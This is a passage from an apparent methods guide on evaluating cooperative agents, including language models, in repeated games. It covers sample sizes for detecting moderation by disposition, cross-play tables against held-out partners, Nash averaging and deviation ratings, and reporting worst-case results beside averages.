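Moderation is the difference between the effects that a change of script has on agents with different dispositions. If the change raises cooperation by 30 points among individualists and 10 points among prosocials, the moderation is 20 points. Estimating moderation takes more data than estimating the average effect of the change.

Suppose researchers divide N people evenly among four combinations of two types and two scripts, and scores within each combination have a standard deviation of σ. They estimate the script's average effect by comparing one half of the sample with the other, so its standard error is 2σ/√N. The moderation is the difference in the script's effect between the two types. They calculate it from four averages, each from a quarter of the sample, so its standard error is 4σ/√N. Estimating the moderation as precisely as the average effect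 therefore requires four times as many people.

The statistician Andrew Gelman popularized a larger figure in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). He explained in 2023 that one factor of four comes from the doubled standard error and the other from assuming that the moderation is half the size of the average effect. The numbers below are for a standard deviation of 40 points and an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

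| What researchers want to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| Average effect of 20 points | About 126 |
| Moderation of 20 points | About 500 |
| Moderation of 10 points | About 2,000 |

How many more people are needed to detect moderation than an average effect of "the same size" depends on what "the same size" means, as *is the power to test an interaction effect less than that for* (2019) points out. Suppose tit-for-tat raises individualists' cooperation by 20 points and leaves prosocials' unchanged. The two effects differ by 20 points, but their average is only 10. Detecting either the difference or the average takes about 500 people, so studying moderation requires no extra participants. If the script has opposite effects on the two types, moderation is easier to detect than the average effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* therefore gives separate sample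 sizes for 12 patterns.

Detecting that a script's effect is weaker, but not absent, in people with a different disposition takes a large sample. Suppose a study of 100 individualists is just large enough to detect the effect. According to calculations on the research-methods blog Data Colada, showing that the effect is absent in prosocials would take 400 people in total. If the effect is only 70% weaker in prosocials, the total rises to about 800.

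Researchers need fewer participants if each person plays against both scripts, as in Amsterdam. If a person's scores against the two scripts correlate at 0.5, this design needs only a quarter as many people as one in which each person faces a single script. Experience with one script may affect play against the next, although Van Lange and Visser found no effect of order. When testing a language model, researchers can avoid this problem by starting each game without any record of the last one.

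Rare types increase the required sample size further. If competitors make up 10% of the sample instead of half, comparing them with everyone else requires about 2.8 times as many people.

Even with a large enough sample, disposition can appear to moderate the effect of an opponent's strategy because of the scale chosen. Suppose tit-for-tat raises prosocials' cooperation from 80% to 95% and individualists' from 50% to 80%. Individualists seem to respond more, by 30 percentage points against 15. But prosocials respond more if the change is measured in odds, since their odds of cooperating multiply by 4.75 (from 4:1 to 19:1) and individualists' by 4 (from 1:1 to 4:1).

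For this reason, *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* warns against interpreting an interaction that is smaller than both main effects. As a rule of thumb, the problem doesn't arise if the two groups score equally against one of the scripts or if their order reverses between scripts. The contrast between prosocials and individualists in the 1975 pattern meets the first condition, because both types cooperate with tit-for-tat.

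More games are easy to run with language models, but supporting a claim about a whole kind of model, such as reasoning models, also requires testing more models of that kind.

### 5. Add held-out and adaptive partners

Held-out partners stop developers from tuning an agent to the test, but only until the developers see the agent's scores. A fair test therefore uses each set of held-out partners only once, so testers need a new set each time.

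Agents built by other people are an easy source of unfamiliar partners. A cross-play table has a row for each tested agent and a column for each partner. The table below uses three of the simple strategies from the ten-round game and shows the tested agent's points.

| Tested agent | With always-defect | With tit-for-tat | With always-cooperate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 10 | 14 | 50 | 24.7 |
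| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 30 | 30 | 23.0 |
| Always-cooperate | 0 | 30 | 30 | 20.0 |

The diagonal shows how each agent does with a copy of itself. There, always-defect scores worst and the other two agents tie at 30. The other cells show that always-cooperate gets nothing from a defector, and that always-defect has a high average only because it can exploit one partner.

Researchers also use cross-play, in which they train several agents separately by the same method and then pair them with each other. If agents do well with copies of themselves but badly with agents from other training runs, they have probably learned private conventions, such as which cook goes first through a narrow passage.

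Wang and colleagues criticize cross-play between trained agents because some test partners may resemble those an agent met in training, which would favor some agents over others. Removing each agent's familiar partners would give different agents different tests. Rankings also depend on which agents are in the pool of partners. In the Concordia contest, Smith and colleagues got a different ranking once the leading agents played one another.

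Tests against partners that learn should come last, because they need the most repetition. In the game of chicken between two learners, each learner finished with about 3 points or about 1, so the standard deviation was about 1. Detecting a difference of half a point between two tested agents would then take about 63 independent runs per agent, whereas the earlier experiment had five. Testers who can't do that many can still use a few runs to look for serious failures, such as an agent that a learning partner quickly teaches to accept almost nothing.

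### 6. Report results by disposition, and the worst case beside the mean

An agent's average depends on which partners are in the table. Adding a second copy of tit-for-tat as a partner in the cross-play table changes the averages to 22.0 for always-defect, 24.75 for tit-for-tat and 22.5 for always-cooperate. Always-defect falls from first place to last, even though the three agents themselves have not changed.

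In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed Nash averaging to stop duplicate agents from affecting a ranking. Their example has three agents that behave like rock, paper and scissors: A nearly always beats B, B nearly always beats C, and C nearly always beats A. All three have the same average score, but adding a copy of C makes B look best and A worst, because B now has two opponents it usually beats and A has two it usually loses to.

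Nash averaging takes its weights from a second game, in which two players each choose a mix of agents and try to beat the other's mix. The best choice is one third each of A, B and C. With two copies of C, each copy gets one sixth, so C's total weight stays the same. Each agent's rating is its average result against this mix, and all three agents again tie.

Balduzzi and colleagues also show that when agents are tested on a set of tasks, a plain average is enough only if each score equals the agent's skill minus the task's difficulty. With partners in place of tasks, this condition means there is no moderation, so the difference between two agents' scores is the same with every partner.

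Their method for agents and tasks uses two imaginary players, one choosing the best mix of agents and the other choosing the hardest mix of tasks. If we treat the partners in the cross-play table as tasks, the second player chooses only always-defect, because no agent earns more than 10 points with it. The ratings are then 10, 9 and 0, and results with the other two partners don't affect them.

When Balduzzi and colleagues compared agents on Atari video games, they rescaled the scores on each task to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling the scores here in the same way gives always-defect no weight and the other two partners half each, and all three agents tie. Which partners get any weight therefore depends on the scale.

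*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that Nash averaging may judge agents on only a few tasks and gives users no way to weight the important ones. Duplicates can also be informative. If two thirds of the partners an agent will meet play tit-for-tat, games against tit-for-tat should count for two thirds of its score. Nash averaging makes more sense when nobody knows the real mix of partners.

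In its original form, Nash averaging also applies only to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to games with any number of players whose interests partly overlap. Among the patterns of joint play in which no player would gain by switching to a single strategy, the method selects the one in which switching would reduce payoffs the most. A strategy's rating is the average change in a player's payoff from switching to it, which is never above zero. Duplicate strategies don't affect the ratings, but the weights still come from a calculation about ideal play, not from the partners an agent will actually meet.

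A simpler protection is to publish the whole table and report the lowest result beside the average. The next table shows each agent's points as a percentage of the maximum possible with each partner (10, 32 and 50 points).

| Tested agent | With always-defect | With tit-for-tat | With always-cooperate | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 100% | 44% | 100% | 81% | 44% |
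| Tit-for-tat | 90% | 94% | 60% | 81% | 60% |
| Always-cooperate | 0% | 94% | 60% | 51% | 0% |

Always-defect and tit-for-tat have the same average, but always-defect has a much lower worst result. The percentages still favor exploitation, since tit-for-tat scores its lowest percentage when it cooperates with a partner that always cooperates. The test should therefore also report the partner's points. In that match, the partner gets 30 points against tit-for-tat and none against always-defect.

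The lowest result is partly bad luck. If nine combinations are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points, the lowest estimate will be about 7 points too low on average. Testers should therefore run that combination again with new games.

With three dispositions and three scripts, a full report needs only nine results, each with its margin of error and the number of agents tested. Readers can then reweight the results to match the mix of dispositions in their own population.
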